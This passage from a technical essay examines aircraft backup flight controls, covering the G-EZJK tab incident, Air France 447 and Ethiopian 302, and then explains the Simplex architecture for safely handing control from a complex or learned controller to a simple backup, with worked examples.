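Rudder power and electric stabiliser trim could have helped, but the test schedule left both off. The captain had written the schedule himself, starting from an unofficial, outdated copy of the procedures that Boeing's test pilots use on new aircraft. Boeing's maintenance manual keeps rudder power and electric trim available during the test, but the captain found it hard to follow and did not use it.

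He could still have turned the trim wheel by hand, as he had six weeks earlier, but he chose not to because he did not want the aircraft to be badly out of trim when the hydraulics came back. The AAIB pointed out that trimming would have reduced the nose-down moment and that the maintenance manual recommends it.

The captain decided to roll because it had worked for him before. In November 2005, he was testing another 737 at 35,000 feet when badly adjusted tabs made it pitch sharply up. He rolled it through about 65 degrees, let go of the controls and restored the hydraulics. The chief test pilot of the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, wrote to congratulate him. Rolling works when the nose is too high because it lets the nose come down, but a steep bank makes the dive worse when the nose is already too low.

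The CAA's handbook was partly to blame. It suggested that "some bank" might help with a large pitch up or down. The test pilot who wrote the passage had meant a brief bank just before restoring power, with the rudder working. The CAA rewrote the passage after the incident.

People who rarely see a backup controller fail will also have little experience to draw on, and the one failure they remember may have turned out the opposite way.

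### A fault that normal flight hides

G-EZJK had flown for more than an hour and a half that afternoon and climbed to 41,000 feet before the captain began the test. The pilots had noticed no problem with the elevators, and even switching off the hydraulic systems one at a time revealed none.

This limits one of the advantages of the 737's design. Pilots use the cables between the column and the elevators on every flight, so they would soon notice a broken cable. But they don't depend on the tab setting until the hydraulics are off, so they can't tell from ordinary flying whether it is right. The same problem could arise with a backup controller that runs in the background while a learned controller operates the machine. Engineers can see that the backup is producing commands, but because the machine isn't following them, they can't tell from this alone whether those commands would keep it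 under control.

According to the AAIB, a flight check was the only way to find out how the tab setting affected the aircraft's trim. The pilots had to turn off working hydraulics to test the backup, and the test was dangerous if the backup was faulty. They could restore the hydraulics with a switch, but a crew with a real double failure could not.

The check flight also served its purpose, revealing the fault before the aircraft carried passengers again. The manual required a flight after any adjustment of the tab. A tab that nobody had adjusted might have gone unchecked for much longer. Until September 2005, British rules required periodic check flights for all aircraft on the British register. European rules then replaced them for the 737 and many other types, and the systematic programme ended.

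In the CAA's database, the AAIB found four reports from before the G-EZJK incident of 737s pitching up or down uncontrollably on check flights, all because of wrongly adjusted elevator tabs. One of them involved G-EZJK's captain, in 2005. In two others the pilots recovered by restoring the hydraulics, and in the remaining one they used the trim. One of the aircraft that pitched down lost 900 feet.

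Four months after the dive, on 19 May 2009, three management captains from the same airline were checking the control forces on another 737-700, G-EZJN. One of them, flying as co-pilot, was the captain from G-EZJK. They had disagreed before departure about which procedure to use, and in the air they missed some steps of the one they used. The aircraft pitched down sharply and rolled to the right. Unsure how to continue, they switched to the airline's other procedure and missed a step in that too, which left the rudder's power control unit without pressure. They then tried to correct the roll with rudder trim, but it had no effect.

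These reports do not show how often a 737's tab is badly set. The CAA's database recorded the checks that went wrong but not how many went well, and the captain of G-EZJK alone thought he had flown about 150 checks on 737s. Even a complete count of checks after tab adjustments would overstate the problem across the fleet, because those are the checks where one would expect to find adjustment errors. But the reports do show that the same mistake kept happening, at more than one airline, and that ground inspections kept missing it.

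The AAIB made six recommendations. In the most relevant one, it asked Boeing to develop a procedure for recognising a badly set tab and to limit how far mechanics could adjust it in a single visit. The manual had let them move it through its whole range at once. With a limit, mechanics could still adjust a tab in the wrong direction, but the next check flight would begin with a smaller upset. The AAIB also recommended clearer test schedules from Boeing and European guidance on training crews who fly these checks.

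By the time the AAIB published its report, Boeing had reworded the flight test and issued further advice on setting the tabs. The AAIB's list of completed actions did not include a way to detect the fault on the ground.

Check flights are risky in general. In an October 2008 safety alert cited by the AAIB, the FAA reported that about a quarter of accidents to turbine-powered aircraft over the previous decade happened on flights without paying passengers. In November 2008, seven people died when an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea off southern France on a demonstration flight at the end of its lease. An operator that tests its backup more often will find more latent faults but also expose more crews to the risks of check flights.

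### Four seconds without elevators on an Airbus A320

The A320 is a fly-by-wire airliner about the same size as the 737. It has three hydraulic systems but no cables that let a pilot move the elevators by muscle power. On 4 August 2026, an Air India A320neo carrying 145 people from Phuket to Delhi was cruising at 36,000 feet when all three hydraulic systems stopped working.

According to the *Preliminary Report* (2026) by India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, the flight control system detected the loss of the green system and, four seconds later, the loss of the blue and yellow systems. The autopilot disconnected a second after that. The blue system came back about four seconds later, and the yellow and green systems followed within a few more seconds.

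The aircraft climbed 372 feet above its assigned altitude and then fell to 292 feet below it. The seat belt signs were off. Twenty-four people needed medical help in Delhi, four of them for serious injuries.

A preliminary Airbus analysis, reported by Reuters, found that the elevators and ailerons were unavailable for about four seconds while the aircraft pitched up. The first officer pushed his sidestick fully forward and got "no direct response". Raj (2026) adds in *Airbus flags hydraulics failure in AI2379 plunge* that the surfaces reportedly moved during those seconds without any command from the pilots.

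In a 737, the first officer's push would still have reached the elevators through the cables instead of having no effect. He would have had to push hard, and with a tab set like G-EZJK's he might not have been strong enough to control the pitch. Manual reversion also might not have prevented the injuries, because a sudden change of pitch can throw people who aren't strapped in before any pilot can react.

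Hindustan Times' *Three hydraulic systems lost at 36,000ft* (2026) reported on 5 September that investigators had not established a cause, and no later finding appears to have been published. Hindustan Times' *Hydraulics fail in seconds, no route diversion* (2026), published the same day, includes among the open questions how the systems recovered so quickly. One of the A320's backups, the power transfer unit, was already out of service. It lets the green and yellow systems pressurise each other without exchanging fluid. Air India had been flying without it since 28 July, as the rules allow. Its absence can't explain the whole event, because the unit does not serve the blue system.

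It is not certain that all three systems lost pressure. Each has two switches that signal low pressure. Airbus's analysis attributed the loss of the actuators to at least two switches showing low pressure, according to Telangana Today (2026), and Raj reports that Airbus asked Air India to check the sensors, switches and wiring. If the signals were false, the A320 lost elevator control because its computers acted on them while the hydraulics still worked. On a 737, a false low-pressure signal would turn on an amber light, and the elevators would still have full hydraulic power.

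## Stepping down from computers in airliners: simpler control modes and the 737's trim wheel

The computers in a fly-by-wire airliner need good data on airspeed, attitude and much else. If the data or the computers fail, the aircraft drops to a simpler mode in which the computers do less and the pilot does more. This resembles a learned controller handing over to a backup more closely than manual reversion does, because the failure affects the part that decides what the control surfaces should do. The 737's stabiliser trim is a similar case, since flight computers can move it and pilots can take over by hand.

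### The Boeing 777's three modes

The 777, Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, has two kinds of electronic unit between the pilot and the control surfaces. Four actuator control units read the positions of the column, wheel and pedals. In normal mode they send these positions to three primary flight computers, which adjust the pilot's signal for airspeed and other conditions, then send back a command for each surface.

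A 777 is unlikely to lose all three of its flight computers. According to Flight International, each computer has three "lanes" that do the same calculation using different microprocessors and separate power supplies. A computer works normally after one lane fails and shuts down if a second does. Airlines can keep flying a 777 indefinitely with one of its nine lanes out of action.

Missing data is a more likely problem. The flight computers drop to secondary mode when an internal fault or a loss of information from other systems leaves them unable to support normal mode, according to *Flight Control Laws*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary. Enderson Rafael, an airline pilot who has flown the 777 and the newer 787, gives unreliable air data as an example in Air Facts Journal. In secondary mode, the computers still process the pilot's signals but use simpler calculations, and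 the elevators and rudder become more sensitive at some speeds. The pilot also loses the autopilot and envelope protection, the functions that discourage stalling, flying too fast or banking too steeply.

In direct mode, the actuator units bypass the flight computers and send the pilots' inputs straight to the actuators. This happens automatically if all three computers fail or the units can't communicate with them. The pilots can also select direct mode with a switch, and Rafael notes that some checklists include this step. The aircraft handles much as it does in secondary mode.

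When a 777 loses envelope protection, the pilot loses a warning, because the protection never prevents the pilot from exceeding a limit. As the aircraft nears a limit, the computers make the column or wheel harder to move, but the pilot can still go past the limit by using more force.

The 777 also has cables to the stabiliser and some of the spoilers, which let the pilots fly straight and level after a complete electrical failure until power returns. Unlike the 737's cables in manual reversion, these carry only the command, and the hydraulics must supply the force. Rafael points out that a 777 can't fly if all three of its hydraulic systems fail, and that Boeing left the backup cables out of the 787.

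### Airbus's control laws

Airbus calls its control modes "laws." Its A330 airliner has five flight control computers, and any one of them can control the aircraft in the most basic law.

In normal law, pulling back the sidestick commands a load factor, the number of g the aircraft pulls, rather than an elevator angle. The computers move the elevators as needed to produce it. If the pilot lets go, the computers hold 1 g and the aircraft keeps flying level, even as its speed changes, with no need to trim. They also prevent the pilot from raising the nose above 30 degrees or banking beyond 67 degrees. The most important limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If this gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The limit allows a pilot to hold the stick fully back without stalling the aircraft.

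| Mode | Typical triggers | What the crew loses | What the pilot's input sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 777 secondary | Computer fault or missing data | Autopilot, envelope protection, yaw damping | Surface positions, after simplified calculations |
| 777 direct | All three flight computers lost or switched off | The same, plus a rudder trim function | Surface positions |
| Airbus alternate 1 | Fault in one elevator or one air data unit | Pitch limits and the guarantee against stalling | Load factor and rate of roll, as in normal law |
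| Airbus alternate 2 | Faults in two air data units, or both engines stopped | Bank limit too, and sometimes all stall and overspeed protection | Load factor in pitch, surface positions in roll |
| Airbus direct | All three primary computers lost, or faults in both elevators | All protections, autopilot, automatic trim | Surface positions |
| Airbus mechanical backup | Temporary loss of all electrical power | Sidestick control | Stabiliser, by trim wheel, and rudder, by pedals |

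Airbus intends mechanical backup only to keep the aircraft level while the crew resets the computers.

Alternate 2 is the awkward step because the aircraft loses its guarantee against stalling, but pulling back on the stick feels much the same to a pilot who has spent years with that protection. The sudden change in handling is in roll.

Unlike manual reversion, these changes of law need a monitor. The A330's computers receive three measurements of airspeed and normally use the middle one. If one differs too much from the others, the computers drop it and average the remaining two. If those two disagree, the computers reject both and switch to alternate 2. They also switch if the airspeed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second, which suggests that something has blocked several probes at once.

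### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 with 228 people on board was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the computers changed to a simpler control mode called alternate 2 law, according to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigators.

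The engines and control surfaces still worked. The left-hand speed reading was correct again after 29 seconds, and such blockages generally clear within a minute or two. The co-pilot at the controls had almost nothing to do in pitch, because alternate law would practically have kept the aircraft level. He had to steady the roll, and he would soon have had to add some thrust, since the engines had stayed at a slightly reduced setting.

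Instead he moved the stick from side to side, almost to its stops, and pulled it back. The nose rose to 11 degrees within ten seconds and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began sounding continuously. The co-pilot selected full thrust and kept pulling. The automatic trim, which still works in alternate law, moved the stabiliser from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and left it there. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell, with its nose up and its angle of attack above 35 degrees. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection but did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes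 after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

The crew had very little help in working out what had gone wrong. The computers had detected the bad airspeeds, but no message on the screen reported them. The messages listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. One gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which might have made the pilots think the danger was flying too fast. Another alarm sounded for 34 of those first 46 seconds.

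The stall warning became misleading. It stopped whenever the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, because the computers rejected readings from the angle-of-attack sensors in so little airflow. In the deep stall, pushing the nose down raised the measured speed and restarted the warning. At least twice, the co-pilot apparently reacted by pulling the nose back up, which silenced it.

Nobody can know why the co-pilot kept pulling, but the BEA suggests several reasons, including surprise, fear of flying too fast and a belief that the aircraft could not stall. His colleague had read out "alternate law", but neither pilot is on record discussing what that meant for a stall.

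Other crews who lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise provide firmer evidence. In the earlier cases that the BEA studied, no crew carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Those crews still kept control of their aircraft. So a surprised crew can usually survive this handover, even though crews rarely respond in the way the designers relied on.

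Training had done little to prepare the two co-pilots. They had practised approaching a stall only at low altitude, in simulator sessions where they knew it was coming. At cruising height, an increase of only about 1.5 degrees in the angle of attack sets off the stall warning.

The computers correctly rejected the airspeeds. But they withdrew the autopilot, automatic thrust and stall protection all at once, when the crew knew least about the situation. Unlike a 737 crew already flying by hand when manual reversion begins, these pilots had been watching an autopilot fly, and one of them suddenly had to take over. Drivers of partly automated cars face a similar problem.

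### How pilots and computers move the 737's stabiliser

The 737's pilots and flight computers can both run the single electric motor that moves the stabiliser. The pilots use thumb switches on their control wheels. Cables connect the stabiliser to two large trim wheels beside the pilots, which spin whenever the motor runs. A pilot can hold a trim wheel to stop the stabiliser, or turn the wheel by hand to move it. Boeing warns in its 737-800 manual that turning the wheels may take more effort "under certain flight conditions".

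The 737-800 has two cutout switches for the trim motor. One disconnects the pilots' thumb switches and the other the autopilot's circuit, so a pilot can stop a faulty computer from trimming the aircraft and still use the motor. On the MAX, either switch disconnects both circuits, so a pilot can't disconnect the computers without also losing the motor.

The 737-800 also has switches at the column that stop the motor if the pilot pulls back while it is trimming nose-down. On the MAX, Boeing exempted MCAS from this safeguard because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back.

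Boeing added MCAS to correct the MAX's handling near a stall. The aircraft's larger engines sit further forward than those on earlier 737s, which made it too easy to pull the nose up at a high angle of attack. If a sensor showed a high angle of attack with the autopilot off and the flaps up, MCAS ran the trim motor nose-down for up to about nine seconds. It relied on one sensor at a time and could start again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming.

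The A330's computers stopped relying on their airspeed sensors when the readings disagreed, but MCAS had no second reading to compare, so it kept acting on a false reading.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 10 March 2019, a 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. Just after lift-off, its left angle-of-attack sensor began to give a false reading, which soon reached 74.5 degrees while the right sensor showed about 15. The table gives the sequence of events from EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the official Ethiopian account. Stabiliser position is in units of roughly one degree, and a lower number means more nose-down trim.

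| Minutes and seconds after the sensor failed | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:39 | The autopilot engaged on the third attempt and stayed on for about half a minute |
| 1:16 | The flaps were up, and MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1 |
| 1:38 | MCAS started again, and the captain trimmed nose-up for nine seconds |
| 1:54 | The crew used the cutout switches, with the stabiliser at 2.3 units and the speed at 332 knots |
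| 2:37 | The speed passed 340 knots, the aircraft's limit |
| 3:05 | The first officer tried to turn the trim wheel by hand |
| 4:27 | The electric trim was back on, at about 367 knots |
| 4:37 | MCAS started again and moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1.0 |
| 5:00 | The recordings ended |

The cutout switches worked. When the computers commanded more nose-down trim five seconds after the crew used them, the stabiliser did not move. But the stabiliser was still far too nose-down, so both pilots had to pull continuously on their columns to keep the aircraft climbing. The average pull over the next two and a half minutes was 94 pounds, well above the 60 pounds or so that a pilot needs to start a change of pitch in manual reversion.

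The captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it wasn't and offered to try it by hand. The voice recorder picked up a click like the sound of the trim wheel's handle folding out, and about five seconds later the first officer reported that trimming by hand wasn't working either. The captain told him to keep pulling.

More than a minute later, the captain said the pitch was "not enough" and then said "put them up", apparently referring to the cutout switches. According to FlightGlobal, the Ethiopian investigators thought the crew was probably looking for another way to relieve the force. With the motor connected again, one of the pilots briefly trimmed nose-up twice. MCAS started again about five seconds after the second attempt. Within a few seconds, the nose dropped from just above the horizon to almost 8 degrees below it. The pilots could not pull it back up, and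 everyone on board died.

### Why the wheel would not turn

Because air loads grow with the square of the airspeed, they increase between 250 knots and 340 by a factor of

(340 / 250)² ≈ 1.85

| Point in the flight | Airspeed | Air load compared with 250 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 332 knots | 1.76 times |
| Aircraft's speed limit | 340 knots | 1.85 times |
| Motor reconnected | 367 knots | 2.16 times |

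The speed was probably above 340 knots when the first officer tried the trim wheel. A footnote in the EAIB report gives 340 knots, but that figure probably comes from the left-hand airspeed, which was reading low because of the false angle of attack. The more reliable right-hand airspeed had already settled between 360 and 375 knots.

The effort needed to turn the wheel depends on the position of the elevators as well as on speed. The stabiliser pivots near the back, and a long screw moves its front edge up or down. To raise the aircraft's nose, the first officer had to bring that front edge down. But both pilots were pulling their columns, which held the elevators up, so the air pushed down behind the pivot and forced the front edge up. Their pull kept the aircraft out of a dive, but it also made the wheel harder to turn.

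Older Boeing manuals describe a way around this. The pilots let the column go forward for a moment, turn the wheel while the load is lighter, pull out of the resulting dive and repeat. The technique needs height, and this crew was only about 3,000 feet above the airport when the first officer tried the wheel.

One pilot tried for five seconds to turn the trim wheel and could not, but two pilots together might have managed it. However, one of them would have had to stop pulling on his column, and the nose dropped whenever only one pilot pulled.

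Nothing suggests that the wheel or its cables were broken. The pilots could probably have used them at 250 knots with the stabiliser near its correct position. But by the time they disconnected the computers, the aircraft was too fast and too far out of trim for one person to wind the stabiliser back by hand. A working backup can be useless if the main system hands over too late. Control engineers would say the aircraft had left the backup's recoverable set, the states from which the backup can still keep it safe.

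The motor could have brought the aircraft back into trim before the crew disconnected it. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second. Its second activation lasted about seven seconds, so it moved the stabiliser about 1.9 degrees. The captain undid that in nine seconds, at a rate of roughly 0.21 degrees a second. To undo the first activation as well, he would have needed about

(4.6 − 2.3) / 0.21 ≈ 11 seconds

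more on the thumb switch. If the crew had used the cutout switches only after those eleven seconds, the pilots would have had much less force to hold and little need for the wheel. This is easy to work out afterwards and was much harder to see in the cockpit, where the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by shaking the column, was going off. From the pilots' point of view, cutting off a motor that kept pushing the nose down was a sensible thing to do.

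### Where the investigators disagree

The EAIB report lists only MCAS in its probable cause. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the cause as "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs due to the false angle of attack.

The French and American investigators agreed that MCAS had contributed but thought the report neglected the crew's part. *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, from France's BEA, points to the minute or so before MCAS first activated. The stick shaker and the disagreeing airspeed displays each called for a procedure that starts with turning off the autopilot and automatic thrust. The airspeed procedure then sets the engines to 80 percent while the flaps are out. But the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, and the engines stayed near take-off power, at about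 94 percent.

The French BEA's argument helps explain why the trim wheel was useless. Reducing thrust would have kept the speed down, and using more electric trim would have reduced the load. The BEA lists the failure to do either among the contributing factors and concludes that the forces on both the column and the trim wheel became "unmanageable".

But the same comments make the crew's failure easier to understand. The pilots most probably never saw the messages about the disagreeing airspeeds. The autothrottle should have changed modes during the climb, but the false angle of attack prevented it. One bad sensor therefore set off MCAS and helped keep engine power so high that the crew could not turn the trim wheel by hand. This is a common-cause failure, although the sensor was not part of the backup.

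The investigators also disagree about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopians suspected an electrical fault, while the French and Americans thought something had hit it, most likely a bird. The cause matters for preventing another sensor failure but makes little difference to the handover, since the computers would have received a false reading either way.

The two explanations of the crash are compatible. MCAS moved the stabiliser further nose-down than it would otherwise have gone, and the crew might still have survived if they had flown slower and used more electric trim. But Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise the problem and use the cutout switches in time. This crew used them 38 seconds after MCAS first activated, which was too late.

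### What regulators changed

Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments* recounts that the crash was the second of a MAX in less than five months and led to a worldwide grounding of 20 months. The FAA's 2020 directive required new software that compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. Under the new software, MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to control the aircraft with the column alone. The flight control computers also check each other's trim commands.

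Regulators also changed the procedures. Under the revised checklist, pilots control their airspeed and relieve the column force with electric trim before using the cutout switches. The checklist also notes that slowing down makes the wheel easier to turn and that both pilots can turn it together. Before flying the MAX again, pilots had to practise trimming by hand in a simulator.

The software makes a runaway stabiliser less likely, and the checklist directly addresses the late handover. A crew that follows the checklist should still be at a manageable speed and nearly in trim when it switches off the trim motor. But the crew has to follow it while surprised, and the Air France crew, also surprised, failed to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the right procedure.

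In December 2022, the US Congress added two requirements for the MAX. One is a further source of angle-of-attack data, which computers calculate from other measurements. The other is a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, so that a crew in the same situation as Flight 302's would face fewer alarms. The deadlines for fitting both are counted from the certification of the MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft.

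None of these changes makes the trim wheel easier to turn at high speed. As of late 2026, a MAX crew that disconnects the trim motor still has to move the stabiliser by hand.

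## Switching from a complex controller to a simple one: the Simplex architecture

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 disconnected the computers from the trim motor when the aircraft was already too fast and too far out of trim for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. Control engineers have a standard design for making such a handover in time, called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simple backup controller while the backup can still control the machine.

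### Software that nobody dared to change

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed Simplex in the 1990s, originally to make it safer to upgrade software in factories and weapons. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found a way to improve a plant's product with a small change to the software. The line manager refused to install the change because the technician who had written the old programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped the whole process.

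Running the same program on several computers and taking a majority vote does not help engineers upgrade the program safely. If they upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority, the system uses the new program's output even when a bug makes it wrong.

Sha and his colleagues proposed using two controllers that need not agree, provided that both meet the safety requirements. They compared this to an airliner's oxygen masks, which are a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin but keep the passengers alive. An engineer can then install an untested controller on a running machine and rely on the old one if the new one fails. Seto, Krogh and colleagues also proposed this in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (1998).

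Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" gave the design its best-known form. In a set of slides on the paper, which has the same title, Foo lists neural networks among the hard-to-verify techniques that suit the complex controller. The backup is a well-understood classical controller that gives up performance for stability. Sha's group also built an online laboratory where anyone could upload a program to balance a real pendulum on a moving cart. Visitors could put bugs in their programs on purpose and watch the laboratory take back control before the pendulum fell.

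### Sorting a list and flying a 777

Sha explains the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a sorting example. Engineers have a slow program they have proved correct and a fast one they can't prove correct. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any items. When it finishes, a short check goes through the list once to confirm the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead.

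The result is always correct, however bad the fast program is, because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting it. Control is harder to check, since there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is the right one. Sha's monitor therefore checks a weaker condition. It calculates where the command would take the machine and allows the command if the backup could still stabilise the machine from there.

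Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller is based on control laws Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Sha's rule is that when the normal controller is flying the 777, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

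The 777 is a good example of pairing a new controller with an old one, but a weaker example of the monitor. The aircraft switches to its secondary mode after a computer fault or a loss of data, and Sha does not describe any check on whether the aircraft is about to leave the range the secondary controller can handle. A pilot is also flying in both modes, while the monitor and backup in a full Simplex design have to work without one.

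### Why the monitor must act early

A car approaching an obstacle gives the simplest example of a recoverable set, the states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. Suppose the backup does nothing but brake at a rate a, after a delay t before the brakes take hold. From a speed v, the car needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

With a delay of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², this gives:

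| Speed | Distance covered during the delay | Distance covered while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 15 m | 90 m | 105 m |

The car is in the recoverable set if the clear road ahead is at least d. At 20 m/s with 45 metres of clear road, the car is outside the set. It hasn't hit anything yet, but if the backup took over, the car would travel 10 metres before the brakes took hold and hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

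In the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) distinguish the states that break no rule now from the smaller set of states from which the machine can keep obeying the rules. Their example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. A monitor that reacts only once a rule is broken is useless, because by then the machine has long since left the smaller set.

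In practice, switching at 50 metres is too late. Suppose the monitor checks the car ten times a second and the complex controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Before the next check, the car could travel another 2 metres and reach 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 51.5 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch if fewer than about 53.5 metres remain.

Crenshaw (2008) builds this margin into the requirements in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a thesis that Sha supervised. In one example, a model car has to stay half a metre from a wall under its backup controller and three-quarters of a metre away under the complex one.

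### Computing the set for harder systems

Few machines have a backup as simple as braking in a straight line. If the backup has to steer, engineers need a way to show that it will keep the machine within its limits from a range of starting states.

One way is to find a Lyapunov function, a number calculated from the machine's state that behaves like energy in a system with friction. It never rises while the backup is in control. Take a car that has drifted y metres from the centre of its lane and is moving sideways at w metres a second. Suppose the backup steers so that the sideways acceleration is −y − w, and let

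V = y² + w²

The rate of change of V is then

2yw + 2w(−y − w) = −2w²

which is never positive. If V starts at 1 or less, it stays there, so the car can never be more than a metre from the centre. If the edge of the lane is a metre away, every state with V ≤ 1 is recoverable. A car that is 0.6 metres off centre and drifting outwards at 0.7 m/s has a V of 0.85, so the monitor can leave the complex controller in charge.

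When a machine's equations are linear, V is a weighted version of the same sum of squares, and the states with V below a given value form an ellipsoid. Standard software finds the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the machine's limits, and the monitor switches to the simple controller when the state reaches the ellipsoid's surface.

The method is cautious because a Lyapunov function can prove that a state is recoverable, but a state that fails the test may be recoverable too. In such a state, the monitor takes control from the complex controller unnecessarily. For example, at 0.6 metres off centre and 0.9 m/s, V is 1.17, so the monitor would already have switched. But solving the equations shows that the backup would bring the car back after it had drifted no further than about 0.9 metres.

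Reachability analysis is more direct. A computer calculates every state the machine could reach from a given starting point and checks that none breaks a limit. It can do this in advance or while the machine is running. *Real Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* combines the two for a pendulum on a cart with limited motor power. The complex controller could safely operate in a region more than twice as large as with the earlier method.

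A table becomes impractical when there are many variables. With 100 values for each variable, the drifting car's two variables need 10,000 entries, but an F-16 model with 16 variables would need 10³², far more than any computer can store. Engineers therefore look for a formula that describes the edge of the set instead of listing its contents. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses barrier certificates, functions that mark a boundary the machine can't cross while the backup is in control. The method derives the switching rule the same way whether algebra or deep learning produced the certificate. The paper applies it to a microgrid, a small local electricity network.

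A recoverable set can also ignore how long recovery takes: a Lyapunov function may show that the backup will bring a machine back to normal, but not how soon. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticise existing ways of designing backups for ignoring recovery deadlines.

### When the model is wrong

All these calculations depend on a model of the machine, and a proof about the model may not hold for the machine itself. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs about 77 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A monitor still set for 5 m/s² could not switch to the backup until 50 metres remain. The car would then hit the obstacle at more than 12 m/s, even though the monitor and the backup both worked as designed.

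If the engineer assumed a wet road all the time, the car would brake 77 metres from an obstacle even on dry roads, where 50 would be enough. Allowing for more error in the model always shrinks the recoverable set and causes more unnecessary switches. Where no precise model exists, as in many chemical plants, engineers may have to find the set by experiment, according to Foo's slides.

A physical failure can also change the machine while it is running, and a backup designed for a machine in working order may not be able to control a damaged one. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that estimates how far the machine has departed from its model, and uses a backup that tolerates a wider range of faults. A 737 that has lost its hydraulics is an extreme case. Its elevators respond so differently that a backup program designed for powered controls would probably fly it badly,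 but a pilot can feel the difference and adapt.

Sensors are another weak point, because the monitor and both controllers may depend on the same ones. Crenshaw notes that the early pendulum experiment could not have handled a faulty sensor. She later worked on a set of model cars that kept colliding, and made the vision system report a confidence level for each car's position so that the other software could stop any car whose position was uncertain.

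### Switching back

After the backup has made the machine safe, a person or program has to decide when the complex controller can resume. Under the simplest rule, which is to switch back as soon as the machine is inside the recoverable set again, the complex controller may soon drive it back to the edge and trigger another switch. If control passes between the two quickly enough, the machine can become unstable even if each controller keeps it stable on its own.

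Engineers can prevent this by using two boundaries, so the machine must be well inside the recoverable set before the complex controller resumes. They can also set a dwell time, the minimum time the backup stays in control.

The change itself can cause a jolt. If the backup is braking at 5 m/s² and the complex controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the passengers feel a sudden change of 7 m/s². A controller with a memory can make this worse. Many speed controllers add up past errors and push harder the longer the car stays below its target speed. Suppose such a controller adds 0.05 m/s² to its command every second for each metre per second of error. If the backup holds the car 5 m/s below the target for 12 seconds, the unused command grows by

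0.05 × 5 × 12 = 3 m/s²

and the car lurches forward when the complex controller resumes. The usual remedy is to reset the controller's memory to match what the machine is doing, or to blend the two commands over a few seconds. The monitor then has to check the blended command, since it comes from neither controller alone.

The original fault may also remain after the system reaches a safe state. On Flight 302, MCAS pushed the nose down again about ten seconds after the crew reconnected the trim motor, because the sensor reading was still wrong. A learned controller that failed on a particular kind of input will usually fail on it again.

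### A delivery robot that gained little from its network

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) gives a full example of a Simplex design, including the switch back. The robot had to follow a path along a pavement and stay within a metre of that path. The complex controller was a neural network trained on recorded runs of existing controllers. The backup controller steered towards a point on the path one metre ahead and never drove faster than 0.5 metres a second.

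To find the recoverable set, they simulated the backup controller from 11,907 starting positions on 100 random paths each, almost 1.2 million runs in all. When the robot started from a state they accepted, it never strayed more than 0.681 metres. The slowest recovery took 12.45 seconds, which they used as the dwell time.

They then ran each controller 30 times on a smoothly curving track and 30 times on one with square corners. The results on the square track were:

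| Controller | Average speed | Greatest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.730 m/s | 1.375 m |
| Badly trained network alone | 0.805 m/s | 2.753 m |
| Backup alone | 0.490 m/s | 0.539 m |
| Network with Simplex | 0.492 m/s | 0.708 m |
| Badly trained network with Simplex | 0.500 m/s | 0.936 m |
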